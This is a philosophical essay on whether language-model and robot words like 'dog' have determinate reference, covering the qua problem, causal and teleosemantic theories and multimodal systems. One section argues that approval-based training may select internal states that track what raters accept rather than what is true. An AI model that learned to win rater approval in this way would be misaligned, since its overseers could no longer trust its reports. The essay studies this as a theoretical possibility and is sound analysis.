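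Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection applies to "dog" as well. They hold that reference is something people do, rather than words, and that facts about a speaker's mind determine how the speaker's words connect to the world. In their view, models lack the mental structures this requires. They still want to be able to call a model's statements true or false, so they suggest that its text can be *about* electrons without referring to them. This doesn't settle the question, because we can ask whether a text is about dogs or mammals just as we can ask which of them a word refers to.

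### A second route to the same word

Suppose engineers now train the model on labelled photographs of dogs and connect it to a camera. Its word "dog" has an inherited route, from dogs through human writers to the training text, and a perceptual route, from dogs through light and a sensor to the network.

The perceptual route might make no difference to reference. Someone who has only read about elms may later learn to recognise them, but that person's word "elm" already referred to elms. In the same way, a model might learn through a camera to apply a word whose referent it had already borrowed. Alternatively, contact through the camera might count as a new grounding in Devitt's sense, another occasion on which perceptual contact attaches the word to a thing.

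If cameras do provide new groundings, we can use the work of Devitt and his co-author Kim Sterelny, Hartry Field, and Gareth Evans to argue that cameras make reference less determinate. These philosophers were writing about human speakers, so applying their work to language models is our inference.

### What a glimpse of a cat attaches a name to

Devitt and Sterelny discuss the qua problem in *Language and Reality* (1987), using Devitt's cat, Nana, as an example. Jutronić (2019) reviews their discussion and the proposed solutions in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*. Someone might name Nana after seeing her peer around a corner. They have had only brief contact with part of her, yet "Nana" names the whole cat for her whole life. Words for kinds raise the same problem, since a dog such as Rex is a sample of both dogs and mammals.

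A single labelled photograph of Rex therefore doesn't settle whether the label names an individual or a kind, or which individual or kind it names. These questions involve both individuation and level-of-kind indeterminacy.

Devitt and Sterelny suggest that the namer must think of the sample under some general category, such as "animal" or "material object". The category does not have to identify the sample by itself, because the namer is also in perceptual contact with the sample. But the proposal no longer explains reference by causes alone, since we also have to explain what makes the namer's thought a thought about animals.

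They require only the people who ground a word, not those who borrow it, to supply a category. People who believed that whales were fish still referred to whales. A text-only model is at most a borrower, so it depends on whatever solution to the qua problem human speakers found. A model that grounds "dog" anew through its camera has to solve the problem itself.

Such a model has already learned "animal" and "object" from text, and an internal state connected with those words might serve as the namer's category. In that case, the inherited route would help determine what the perceptual route attaches the word to, which is the reverse of what people usually expect from adding a camera.

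### Can causation choose the property by itself?

Max Deutsch argued in 2023 that there is no qua problem for words that name kinds. Causes often work through only some of their properties. If someone pours hot acid into a glass beaker and the beaker breaks, the heat may have broken it while the acidity made no difference. When Adam meets a strange animal in a forest and says "I dub this an 'elephant'", he says it because the animal is an elephant, not because it is loud. Deutsch concludes that the word refers to elephants and that we can explain why without appealing to a description in Adam's mind.

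Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, replies that this gives too many properties. She takes a property to be causally relevant if the effect would not have happened without it. Both the acid's heat and the thickness of the glass pass this test for the beaker's breaking. A beaker can break for several reasons, but a word needs a single referent. Adam would not have spoken if the elephant had been microscopic or on the other side of the world, so its size and location are relevant too. So is every step between the elephant and the utterance, including Adam's perception of it and his intention to name something.

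Papic argues that restricting the test to properties of the animal in front of Adam would assume we already know which thing he is naming, which is a large part of the problem. We also can't single out one factor as the cause and treat everything else as a background condition. People explaining why a house burned down usually mention the candle and not the oxygen, but that choice depends on their interests.

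The test gives a similar result for a camera pointed at Rex. If Rex had been a cat, a well-trained model would not have output "dog". If he had not been a mammal, he would not have been a dog, so the model would not have output "dog" then either. Being a dog and being a mammal are therefore both causally relevant to the output. Ordinary causal relevance does not determine the referent, though Papic's reply leaves open that some more selective causal relation could.

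### Words with more than one source

So far we have considered what one contact with one thing might attach a word to. In *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973), Hartry Field considered a word whose established use fits two things. Newton held that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass does not depend on who measures it. Physicists now distinguish two quantities. A body's rest mass *m*₀ is the same for every observer. Its relativistic mass is

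*m* = *m*₀ / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *v* is the body's speed and *c* is the speed of light. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. Momentum is relativistic mass times velocity, but only rest mass is the same for everyone. Each quantity therefore satisfies one of Newton's two principles and violates the other.

Field argued that no fact about Newton's use made "mass" refer to one quantity rather than the other, and that the word partially referred to both. On his account, a sentence is true if it is true on every choice of partial referent, false if it is false on every choice, and otherwise neither. "An elephant has more mass than a mouse" is therefore true, while "Momentum is mass times velocity" is neither true nor false. The claim that both of Newton's principles hold is false, because each choice makes one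 of them false.

In *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973), Evans reports that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. It now refers to the island because Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name there. Polo intended to use the name as his informants did, which seems to meet Kripke's condition for passing on a name. If meeting that condition were enough to preserve reference, "Madagascar" would still refer to the mainland.

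These discussions provide an argument that additional connections to the world increase the number of things a word might refer to. A model's "dog" is already connected to dogs through text. Training on labelled images also connects it to mammals, to light and to mislabelled foxes. The example of "Madagascar" shows that new connections can affect what a word refers to even when nobody intended to change its meaning. The example of "mass" shows that a word can be useful for a long time without a single referent. If nothing gives one connection priority, "dog" would partially refer to several of these things.

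### Why repeated contact might outweigh stray causes

Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. Most of what people came to believe about Madagascar derived from the island, so "Madagascar" came to refer to the island. Evans did not conclude from this case that names generally have several referents. Koch adapts Evans's proposal to models by treating statistical data about the words that surround a name as the associated information. The name then refers to the dominant source of the information in the people whose texts supplied the data.

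Evans holds that a source covering much of a person's life can outweigh one that gives great detail about a small part of it, so dominance does not depend only on the amount of information. This makes it harder to predict what happens when a model has both text and a camera. Text about dogs covers their ancestry, diseases and habits, while images add detail about how they look, and we could not determine which source is dominant by counting words and pictures.

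Devitt explains the same cases by multiple groundings, where one mistake among many correct groundings has little effect. If the mistakes accumulate, reference can shift, and Devitt uses Field's idea of partial reference for words in the middle of such a shift. If a model trains on 10,000 images labelled "dog" and 20 of them show foxes, this view gives little reason to say its word refers to foxes. If half of them show foxes, counting groundings won't exclude foxes, though the word's much larger inherited history might.

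Repeated encounters can also help settle whether something represents horses or animals in general, which a single encounter leaves open. Jutronić describes Dan Ryder's theory of mental representation, which is based on a computational model of the brain's cortex. In that model, a cell adjusts its connections until its inputs predict one another, so it comes to track the source of a pattern of correlated features. Horses neigh and have hooves and manes, while animals in general share more abstract features, such as moving by themselves. If the correlations typical of horses explain how the cell acquired its ability, it represents horses. It is uncertain whether artificial networks work similarly enough for this explanation to carry over.

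These replies are much weaker when the candidates always occur together, as dogs, dog-stages and dog parts do. Repeated contact with dogs can outweigh occasional contact with foxes, but ten thousand photographs of dogs also provide ten thousand contacts with dog-stages and dog parts, so repetition alone can't make any of the three dominant.

### What the two sides are counting

One side says that perception leaves fewer possibilities, and the other says that it creates more. They are measuring different things. Let *C* be a set of facts that an acceptable interpretation must respect, and let *A*(*C*) be the set of interpretations that respect them all. If we add a fact *f*, every interpretation that respects the larger set also respected the smaller one:

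*A*(*C* ∪ {*f*}) ⊆ *A*(*C*).

New constraints can therefore only shrink the set of acceptable interpretations or leave it as it was.

Now let *L* be the causal links between a word and the world, and let *K*(*L*) be the set of things that those links connect to the word. If we add a link *l*, everything that was connected before is still connected:

*K*(*L*) ⊆ *K*(*L* ∪ {*l*}).

New links can only enlarge the set of causally connected candidates or leave it as it was.

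These claims are compatible because a camera supplies both constraints and links, so the number of acceptable interpretations may go up or down. More candidates produce more indeterminacy only if nothing selects among them. If a theory always selected the dominant source, a word could be connected to thousands of things and still have one referent, unless two sources were equally dominant.

The claim that a camera adds candidate referents also assumes that a word can refer only to things causally connected to it. The permutation argument doesn't assume this, so light and pixels were already possible referents without the camera. Someone who holds that causal theories are "just more theory" will also think that the camera doesn't rule out any referents.

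The claim about constraints assumes that new facts don't weaken the effect of old ones. That assumption can fail if a word's reference depends on which of its sources is dominant. The name "Madagascar" had a clear referent when it was connected only to the mainland. Its reference may have been indeterminate for a time after people began to associate it with the island, while neither source was dominant. On such a theory, a new fact can make a word's reference less determinate, even though adding a constraint can't.

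### Four landmarks in a row

For example, a lighthouse, a church, a windmill and a water tower stand in a row, in that order. A model's training text uses the names Alpha, Bravo, Charlie and Delta for them, but states only that Alpha is next to Bravo, Bravo is next to Charlie, and Charlie is next to Delta. There are 4! = 24 ways to assign the four names to the four landmarks, but only two fit the text. Alpha is either the lighthouse or the water tower, and the other names follow in order along the row.

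The names might also refer to whole landmarks, to parts of them or to brief stages of them. Suppose that all four names work the same way, and count "parts" as one option. The text then allows 2 × 3 = 6 interpretations. (If each name could go its own way, there would be 2 × 3⁴ = 162.)

Now the model receives a picture of the lighthouse labelled "Alpha". If an interpretation must respect this link, the reversed order is ruled out and three interpretations remain. But the lighthouse affected the model through its lit surface, the light that travelled to the camera, and the pixel values. If each of these also counts as a possible referent, with the other names interpreted to match, there are six interpretations again. Adding the resulting activity inside the network makes seven.

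| What we count | Orders | Possible kinds of referent | Interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2 | whole, part, stage | 6 |
| Text and a labelled view | 1 | whole, part, stage | 3 |
| The same, with three intermediate causes | 1 | whole, part, stage, surface, light, pixels | 6 |
| The same, with a fourth | 1 | whole, part, stage, surface, light, pixels, network activity | 7 |

This comparison is unfair because it leaves out the intermediate causes of the text, which makes the camera seem first to help and then to do harm. Someone saw the lighthouse before writing about it, so its surface, the light that reached the writer's eyes and the image on the writer's retinas all contributed to the text. If we allow these three as referents from the start, the text alone permits 2 × 6 = 12 interpretations. The labelled view removes one of the two orders, which leaves six interpretations,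 but the pixels and the light that reached the camera add two, so the total falls to 8.

The count also depends on how we divide the chain. Counting the light before and after it passes through the lens as two candidates would raise the total without changing anything about the model or the lighthouse. The surface is part of the lighthouse, so we may have already counted it. We learn little from the total until we know which kinds of indeterminacy it contains.

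The labelled view rules out the reversed order, though causal theorists disagree about what it achieves. If reference had previously depended only on the sentences in the text, it was unsettled whether "Alpha" referred to the lighthouse or the water tower until the labelled view was added. On Kripke's account, "Alpha" already referred to the lighthouse because the writers had learned the name from people who used it for the lighthouse. In that case, the labelled view helps the model recognise Alpha without changing what the name refers to.

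Individuation indeterminacy remains, because any picture of the lighthouse also shows a part and a stage of it.

Causal-chain indeterminacy already affects text-only models, and adding a camera extends it to light and pixels that played no part in producing the text. Additional causal routes may also help reduce the indeterminacy. A blind writer can learn about a dog by touching it, so dogs can contribute to the use of "dog" without any light reaching the writer's eyes. The philosopher Fred Dretske used a second channel to argue that a state can represent the object rather than the signal. But several routes to the dog make it the referent only if the correct theory of reference favours what the routes have in common.

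## Theories of function: which stage of the causal chain a state represents

Dretske's argument that a second channel can make a state represent the object belongs to a tradition that first explains what internal states represent, then uses that to explain what words refer to. When a dog is in view, a pattern of activity occurs in a network. If that pattern represents the dog, and the network outputs "dog" because of it, the word may get its referent from the pattern. That leaves the question of why the pattern represents the dog rather than another of the pattern's causes. Most philosophers in this tradition answer by appealing to the pattern's function.

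### A dog flap that lets in foxes

Suppose a camera in a garden sends images to a small network, and a flap in the kitchen door opens whenever an internal state of the network, D, becomes active. D becomes active when a dog approaches, but also when a fox approaches at dusk, because the two look alike in poor light.

We would naturally say that D represents dogs and is wrong when a fox activates it, but the simplest theory of representation doesn't allow this. On that theory, a state represents whatever it reliably indicates, as smoke indicates fire. D doesn't reliably indicate a dog, since it is sometimes active when there is only a fox. It does reliably indicate that there is either a dog or a fox at dusk, so the theory implies that D represents this and is correct when the fox appears. We can treat any other mistake the same way, by adding its cause to what the state represents, so on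 this theory no state could ever be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the unwanted content, "dog or fox at dusk", is a disjunction.

The distality problem makes matters worse. Imagine that D has been active 1,000 times, 960 times for dogs and 40 times for foxes.

| What D might represent | Times it was present when D was active |
|---|---|
| A dog | 960 |
| A dog, or a fox at dusk | 1,000 |
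| Dog-like light at the lens | 1,000 |
| A dog-like array of pixel values | 1,000 |

Of the four, the dog correlates least with D. If D represents a dog-like array of pixels, then D is not mistaken when a fox triggers it, because the array was dog-like. A theory that explains why D is mistaken about the fox must therefore also imply that D refers to something in the garden.

In 1981 Dretske suggested that a learning period fixes what a state represents. A teacher makes sure that only dogs activate a state D, and if a fox activates D after the lessons end, that is an error. Jerry Fodor objected that if a fox had walked past at dusk during the lessons, it would have activated D too. So even during the lessons, D carried only the information that a dog or a fox at dusk was there. Fodor also doubted that a child's learning period has a definite end. Engineers often stop training a network on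 a definite date, but that doesn't answer his objection about the fox.

### Dretske's argument from several senses

In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, which may differ from what it actually indicates on some occasion. He saw that this does not automatically solve the distality problem. Some marine bacteria have tiny internal magnets that align them with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, this guides them down and away from surface water, whose oxygen is toxic to them. If the magnets have the function of indicating where there is little oxygen, someone who lures the bacteria to the surface with a bar magnet causes a misrepresentation. But if their function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are working perfectly, even though the bacteria still need to avoid oxygen.

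Dretske thought that a more complicated creature could escape this problem. We can adapt his argument by adding a microphone to the dog flap, so that D becomes active when the network receives either a dog-like image or the sound of a bark. The causes along the two routes are:

- dog → reflected light → pixel values → D
- dog → sound waves → microphone signal → D

D can now occur without a dog-like image, if the dog is barking behind a hedge, and without a bark, if the dog is quiet. The dog is common to both routes, so Dretske would conclude that D's function is to indicate the dog.

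Dretske then considered the objection that D might have the function of indicating that *this signal or that signal* is present, since one of the two is present on every occasion. He answered that a creature capable of learning by association has no fixed list of signals. If the network learns that the jingle of a collar goes with dogs, a third signal will activate D, and it may learn a fourth next week. No disjunction of signals stays the same throughout the system's life, but the dog does.

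There seems to be good reason to say that D represents the dog, rather than any signal that the system has learned, or ever will learn, to treat in this way. The set of such signals doesn't change over time, but they have nothing in common apart from their connection with dogs, and that connection explains why the system learned them. This reason depends on what explains the learning, not simply on how many senses the system has.

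Dretske's reply applies less neatly to a model whose weights are fixed during use, because no new signals can then be added to its list. A defender could point to the training period, when the list was still growing. The argument also doesn't strictly require a sensor, since many different strings, such as "terrier" and "barked at the postman", might activate one state of a text-only model. But all of those routes pass through text, so the state might still represent something about the text. A camera adds a route that doesn't pass through text, which would help rule this out if images and text activated the same state.

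A second sense eliminates only the candidates between the dog and the network. Looking for shared causes doesn't exclude things further back in the chain, such as Rex's parents, who are causes of both the light he reflects and his barks. It also doesn't exclude dog-stages, dog parts or mammals, which are present on both routes whenever Rex is.

### What depends on what

Fodor's own solution, in *A Theory of Content* (1990), does not appeal to functions. He noticed that the connection between foxes and D depends on the connection between dogs and D, but not the other way round. If dogs stopped activating D, foxes would stop too, because they activate it by looking like dogs. But foxes could stop activating D while dogs continued, for example if the owner bought a better camera. Fodor called this relation asymmetric dependence and held that a state represents the cause on which its other causes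 depend.

This handles the fox case well but seems to give the wrong answer about pixels. Dogs activate D only through pixel patterns, so the connection between dogs and D appears to depend on the connection between pixels and D. Fodor replied, much as Dretske had, that people can recognise a dog by indefinitely many signs, so the connection with dogs would survive the loss of any one of them. Extra channels strengthen this reply because they provide more ways to keep the connection. They don't help distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, which Fodor tried to separate by how words combine.

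### What uses the signal

In "Biosemantics" (1989), Ruth Millikan looks at the other end of the process and asks what the systems that use a signal, which she calls its consumers, need to do their job. Her theory is a form of teleosemantics, the family of theories on which a state represents what it was selected or trained to carry information about. A signal in a frog makes it snap its tongue at a small dark thing. This helps the frog survive only if the thing is food, so on Millikan's view the signal represents food. Similarly, the consumer of D is the flap. Opening the flap serves its purpose only when a dog comes in, not when the pixels merely look like a dog, so on this view D represents a dog.

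On Millikan's theory, giving a model a second sense matters less than giving its states a use. A camera adds information, but an arm or a flap adds actions that can succeed or fail depending on what is in the garden. This removes most of the indeterminacy about which stage of the causal chain a state represents, though perhaps not the indeterminacy about how general a kind it represents. If Rex is the only animal that ever comes in, we can explain the flap's success equally well by saying that it admitted Rex, a dog or a pet.

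Karen Neander thought that Millikan paid too little attention to what the detector can do. A frog will also snap at a small pellet, because its visual system responds to size, shape and motion, not to nutritional value. In Neander's view, the signal represents a small, dark, moving thing, even though such things matter to frogs because they are usually food. She places this thing outside the eye because the visual system responds to the thing by responding to light, not the other way around. Her theory would therefore also place D's referent in the garden, but D might represent anything that looks like a dog, including a cardboard dog. A microphone could narrow this to things that also sound like dogs. It is not obvious that any number of such additions would turn a collection of perceptible features into the kind *dog*.

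Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), asks which correlation most directly explains how a system does what evolution or learning has shaped it to do. D correlates with dog-like light, but this helps the flap let dogs in only because the light correlates with dogs. D's correlation with dogs explains the success more directly, so Shea's theory favours the dog over the light as what D represents. An extra channel helps if it contributes to the success, but one can be enough. Dogs and dog-stages seem to explain the success equally well, and Shea accepts that the contents of simple systems may be somewhat indeterminate.

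Peter Schulte, in "Perceiving the World Outside" (2018), appeals to perceptual constancy, the capacity to respond in the same way to a thing even when the signals it produces vary. Rex's image is large when he is near and small when he is far away, bright in the sun and dark in the shade. If the network has the function of producing D throughout these changes, then no single pattern of light accounts for D, and Schulte concludes that D represents the thing outside. His solution has the same structure as Dretske's but uses many views instead of many senses, so one camera is enough. But every one of those views is a view of a mammal, a dog, a dog-stage and some dog parts, so the views don't determine which of these D represents.

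If these theories are right, they also exclude most permuted interpretations, since cherries play no part in explaining why the flap works. But this assumes that functions, causes and explanations determine content, so someone who regards a causal theory as "just more theory" will object to a theory of function for the same reason.

### How training could give a text-only model world-involving states

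Coelho Mollo and Millière don't choose between these theories. Their two conditions, both kept in the final version of their paper, are that a state carries information about the world and that selection has given it the function of doing so. Most of the theories share these conditions.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in their 2025 preprint that text can meet the first condition through testimony, just as testimony lets people who have never been near enriched uranium talk about it. This condition is easy to meet because every effect carries information about its causes. The system must also use the information and be able to get things wrong. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, but certain drawings activate them where there is no edge. This response counts as an error because evolution selected the neurons for detecting edges, just as it selected hearts for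 pumping blood.

The selection condition is harder to meet for a model that learns to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish the model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from any ultimate functions it fulfils by doing so. Their simplest argument concerns posttraining. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. Internal states that carry information about the world survive because they help produce true answers, so they acquire the function of carrying that information. The model doesn't have to be accurate all the time, because a state with this function can fail to fulfil it.

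Jumbly Grindrod objects that posttraining contributes little to what makes language models impressive, so it would be odd if it made the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system is impressive is a separate question from whether its states represent the world, since a simple organism can have such states and a complex machine can produce impressive outputs without them.

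They argue more tentatively that pretraining is sometimes enough. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Its activity still came to encode whether each square was empty, held the current player's disc, or held the opponent's. When researchers changed this activity as if a disc had been flipped, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered position. Tracking the board is more efficient than memorising every sequence of moves, so training favoured states that track it.

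The example supports the claim that prediction can select for states that track something beyond the sequence of moves, but it is less clear what they track. In one version of the experiment, a program generated the games by making random legal moves, without any physical discs or board. The states might represent positions in an abstract game or the contents of the program's memory, and correct prediction of the moves is compatible with either.

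On this account, two identical models can differ in what they refer to because their histories differ. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained "Swamp LLM" whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained model exactly. It would produce the same outputs, but they hold that its states would represent nothing. Connecting both models to identical cameras would therefore not make them refer to the same things, at least until the untrained one had begun to learn.

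### Why a camera or a body may add nothing

A network trained on recordings from the sensorigraph, an imaginary implant, has rich sensory data, but that data alone does not give it reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière add in their 2023 preprint that the network is never in live causal contact with the recorded objects.

This thought experiment is in some tension with their later argument from pretraining. If predicting Othello moves can favour states that track the board, then predicting the next few seconds of someone's life should favour states that track the dogs they meet. The sensorigraph shows that links between words and sensory recordings don't constitute reference, but a network trained on such recordings might still have it.

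CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, raises a similar question. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that its states carry information about the world, but they doubt that training gives those states the function of carrying it, because training rewards only correct matches. Yet next-token prediction also rewards only correct predictions. If tracking the board is an efficient way to predict Othello moves, tracking dogs might be an efficient way to match pictures with captions. The argument is stronger for Othello because it has exact rules and photographs don't, but this looks like a difference of degree.

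Their case is more convincing for systems whose language model isn't trained further. Some vision-language models, such as Flamingo, combine an image network with a language model whose weights are frozen, so training adjusts only the parts that connect the two. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the combined system keeps whatever reference the language model already had, and the connection to images adds sensorimotor grounding but no new referential grounding.

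SayCan, described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), applies the same design to a robot with a fixed set of skills, such as finding a can or picking one up. A language model estimates how useful each skill would be as the next step in carrying out an instruction. A separate component estimates how likely the robot is to succeed at that skill in its current situation, and the system multiplies the two numbers. Suppose someone asks for a can of cola, and the language model gives "pick up the can" 0.6 and "find a can" 0.3. If no can is in sight, the other component might give them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a can first.

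This arrangement performed nearly twice as well as a language model alone in the designers' tests. But if the robot drops the can, nothing in the language model changes, which fits the view in Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post that such a body adds nothing to what the model can refer to. The component that estimates success, however, was trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever leads to reward, so its states may have the function of tracking cans the robot can pick up. SayCan as a whole might therefore contain states that robotic experience has given new referents, although the states that produce its words are not among them.

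On this account, multimodality and embodiment are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. A system can have a camera and a body without its experience shaping the states that matter. In vision-language-action models, experience does shape those states, but the training method determines how directly success in the world shapes them. A model that learns by copying records of a person's movements is rewarded for matching the records, much as a text-only model is rewarded for matching text. Success in the world shapes the states more directly when a model is trained on the outcomes of its own movements.

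### Dogs, and what raters call dogs

A state could meet both conditions for referring and still have several equally good candidate referents, because selection distinguishes between two candidates only if they affect success differently.

In posttraining, a vision-language model might label pictures while human raters approve or reject the labels. Of 1,000 pictures that the raters think show dogs, 980 might show dogs and 20 might show foxes. The raters would approve 980 labels from a model whose label "dog" tracked dogs perfectly, and all 1,000 from a model whose label tracked what raters call a dog. If the model can learn to predict the raters' mistakes, training will favour the state that tracks their verdicts.

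Raters usually approve "dog" because there is a dog in the picture, so dogs help explain why states that track the raters' verdicts survive. The word therefore need not refer to whatever raters call a dog. But the verdict explains the reward more directly. Shea's test, which favoured the dog over the light when the job was to let dogs in, seems to favour the verdict when the job is to win approval. Coelho Mollo and Millière's example avoids this result by stipulating that the judges reward truth, but real judges can reward only what seems true to them. The engineers wanted accurate labels, but on a theory that derives functions from actual selection, their wishes don't settle what training selected for.

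Rewarding the model for what it says about pictures also does little to settle whether its states represent dogs or dog-like images. The raters see the same pictures, so a convincing photograph of a cardboard dog would deceive them as well. Training a robot to clip a lead to a dog's collar does more to separate the two, because the attempt fails if the robot reaches for a poster of a dog. Such training can favour a state that distinguishes dogs from posters, and the presence of a dog explains the robot's successes better than the presence of a dog-like image.

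Even then, something has to measure success, such as a person with a button or a second camera, and the robot's state might represent whatever that person or camera accepts as a dog on a lead. We can reduce this problem by using several measures that make different mistakes, which applies Dretske's strategy to the reward instead of the senses. Success does not reduce individuation indeterminacy, because whenever the lead attaches to a dog, it also attaches to a dog-stage and a dog part. If the robot is never rewarded for telling dogs from other mammals, it may also remain undetermined whether its state represents dogs or mammals in general.

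Coelho Mollo and Millière might not be troubled by this. In a footnote to the 2025 preprint, they call worries about the determinacy of content "misguided" once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That is reasonable for dog-stages, because an engineer would make the same predictions about the robot whether its state represented dogs or dog-stages. But it is a poor reason to ignore the raters, because a model that tracks dogs will behave differently from one that tracks the raters' verdicts whenever the raters are wrong. According to the blog post, a theory of content should help predict how a system will behave.

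The post suggests that the contents of a model's states need not match human concepts. If so, the robot's state might track animals that its gripper can fit a lead to, including most dogs and some goats but no very small puppies. Such content would be unfamiliar but could be quite determinate. It would be harder to settle what the word "dog" refers to when the robot uses it. Koch holds that the model inherits the human referent along with the word, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the meaning of outputs derives from the internal states that produce them. If both sources contribute to the word's meaning and neither has priority, training on success will have made the state's referent more definite but the word's referent less so.

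### Whether selection by human raters counts

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the whole approach. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the paper cites work from 2026.) In his view, a child who learns the word "cat" is already connected to cats by seeing, touching and caring about them. Reference consists in coordinating this experience with the public use of the word. A text-only model learns only the public use, so it has no experience to coordinate with it.

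Cojocariu also has an objection that doesn't depend on this view of experience. He argues that teleosemantics got its credibility from the case of animals, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. A frog whose prey detector misfires goes hungry. A language model, however, is selected for producing acceptable language, and that selection is connected to the world only through the human raters. He concludes that the theory has no explanatory force for language models.

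That conclusion seems too strong. A handler trains a sniffer dog by rewarding it when the handler believes it has found explosives. The handler supplies the standard of success, but few people would deny that the dog learns to detect explosives. The dog can smell them, whereas a text-only model has no comparable contact with what it is rewarded for describing. But this objection concerns the causal link, not borrowed selection, and it doesn't apply to a robot that learns from its own attempts.

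The objection is more persuasive as an argument about what a model's states represent. A fly feeds a frog whether or not anyone judges that the frog has caught one. But when a model's rewards depend on a rater's judgement, its states could represent that judgement, a possibility that doesn't arise for the frog's signal. Training on physical success makes this interpretation less plausible but doesn't always rule it out.

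The frog isn't a clear case of determinate representation, however. Millikan and Neander agree about how frogs catch flies but disagree about whether the frog's signal represents food or small, dark, moving things. Requiring experience as well would not obviously help. Whenever a child encounters a cat, the child also encounters a mammal, a temporal stage of a cat and part of a cat, so something about the child would have to explain why the experience is of a cat.

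## Attention, intention and correction as ways to single out a referent

Attention might be part of what the child contributes. Light from the whole room reaches the child's eyes, but the child follows the cat and ignores the sofa. In *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference*, Raftopoulos and Müller (2002) argue that following an object gives "this" and "that" their referents when we use them for things we can see.

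### Following an object without recognising it

Raftopoulos and Müller want to avoid explaining one representation by another, so they look for a link to the world that requires no concepts. In their account, the visual system selects an object as a distinct thing that lasts through time, and it also recognises the object as a certain kind of thing, such as a house. They argue that selection comes first and can happen without recognition.

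When the visual system selects an object, it opens an "object file", a temporary record that it maintains mainly by using the object's position and movement. It adds details such as colour later. Raftopoulos and Müller's evidence includes a 1988 experiment by Pylyshyn and Storm. People watched a set of shapes, some of which the experimenters marked at the start, and had to keep track of the marked ones as all the shapes moved independently. They could do this only by following the shapes' movements, because the shapes looked the same. Looking at an object for about a third of a second also singles it out, much as pointing a finger at it does.

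Suppose Rex and another beagle who looks just like him are running around a garden. If a viewer's object file follows Rex, the viewer can call him "that" without knowing any difference between the two dogs, or even while mistaking him for a fox. The file helps settle which individual the viewer refers to, but not which kind a new word names, so someone who points at Rex to introduce the word "dog" still faces the qua problem. Raftopoulos and Müller present their account as only a first step towards explaining how concepts refer.

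Object files give only limited help in ruling out parts and stages as referents. A file that stays open while Rex crosses the garden seems to track a lasting animal, but a defender of Quine could say that it tracks a connected series of dog-stages. Object files also don't distinguish animals from pictures of them, since viewers in tracking experiments follow shapes on a screen much as they would follow dogs.

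A robot could have a similar mechanism, because tracking software can keep a numbered box around one moving thing from frame to frame. If the robot's language model used that record when it output "that one", we would have some reason to say the phrase referred to the thing in the box. A model that receives only a single photograph can't use this mechanism, because tracking requires a series of frames.

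### Which bat is stuck in the window?

Attention can pick out a thing, but speakers also mean something by their words. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that what language models produce has no meaning. Their premises are that words have literal meanings on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

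To support the premise about intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a cricket bat. Everyone else can see this and assumes that she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to choose the other meaning.

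They extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous. Any set of sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something must connect a speaker's words to the conventions of one of them. "Boot" can mean the storage space of a car in British English but not in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention helps determine which variety she is speaking. The intention doesn't have to be a conscious plan. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and her intention consists in her thought about the animal explaining what she says.

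Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to deny that models have even these modest intentions. Software breaks text into tokens without regard to meaning, and it gives "bat" the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. Training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, so any beliefs it has would be about tokens. The software also chooses each token partly at random, whereas Sita chooses among words that would express the same belief.

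The argument about vectors holds only for the vector each token starts with. In a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, each layer adjusts a token's vector based on the surrounding tokens. Rhee points out that "Paris" therefore has a different internal representation in a sentence about the Louvre than in one about Paris, Texas. A model can also have different internal states for the two kinds of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can correctly reply that having two states doesn't make one of them about animals. But the disagreement is then about what gives internal states their content, which teleosemantics claims to explain.

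### What a camera would change

One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons is that models trained only on text have no information about the things words refer to. A camera would remove that reason but not the others. Engineers also train transformers on images, brain scans and protein data after converting them into tokens. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say the resulting vectors don't record what kind of data they came from. Their argument implies that a camera would give the model more vectors to process but no intentions.

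But a model with a camera can make Sita's mistake. Suppose a robot receives a blurred image of the cricket bat, outputs "A bat is stuck in the window", warns that it may bite and fetches a net. The internal state behind the word "bat" seems to be the one the robot uses for the animals. This state explains the robot's words in much the way Sita's concept explains hers, so the robot's sentence is arguably false too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that the state is about animals.

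Sita's intention selects the animal rather than the cricket bat because she has a separate concept for each. It doesn't explain why her concept of the animal applies to bats rather than to bat-stages or undetached bat parts. An intention to refer to bats must itself be about bats, so it can resolve an ambiguity only if something else has settled what the speaker's concepts refer to.

Another of their thought experiments shows more clearly what images can add. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of its texts were also the same, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English. They conclude that models respond to statistical patterns, not to whether anyone could understand the text. A defender of causal theories can accept that the weights would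 be the same and still hold that the two models' words differ in meaning because their histories differ, as on Twin Earth.

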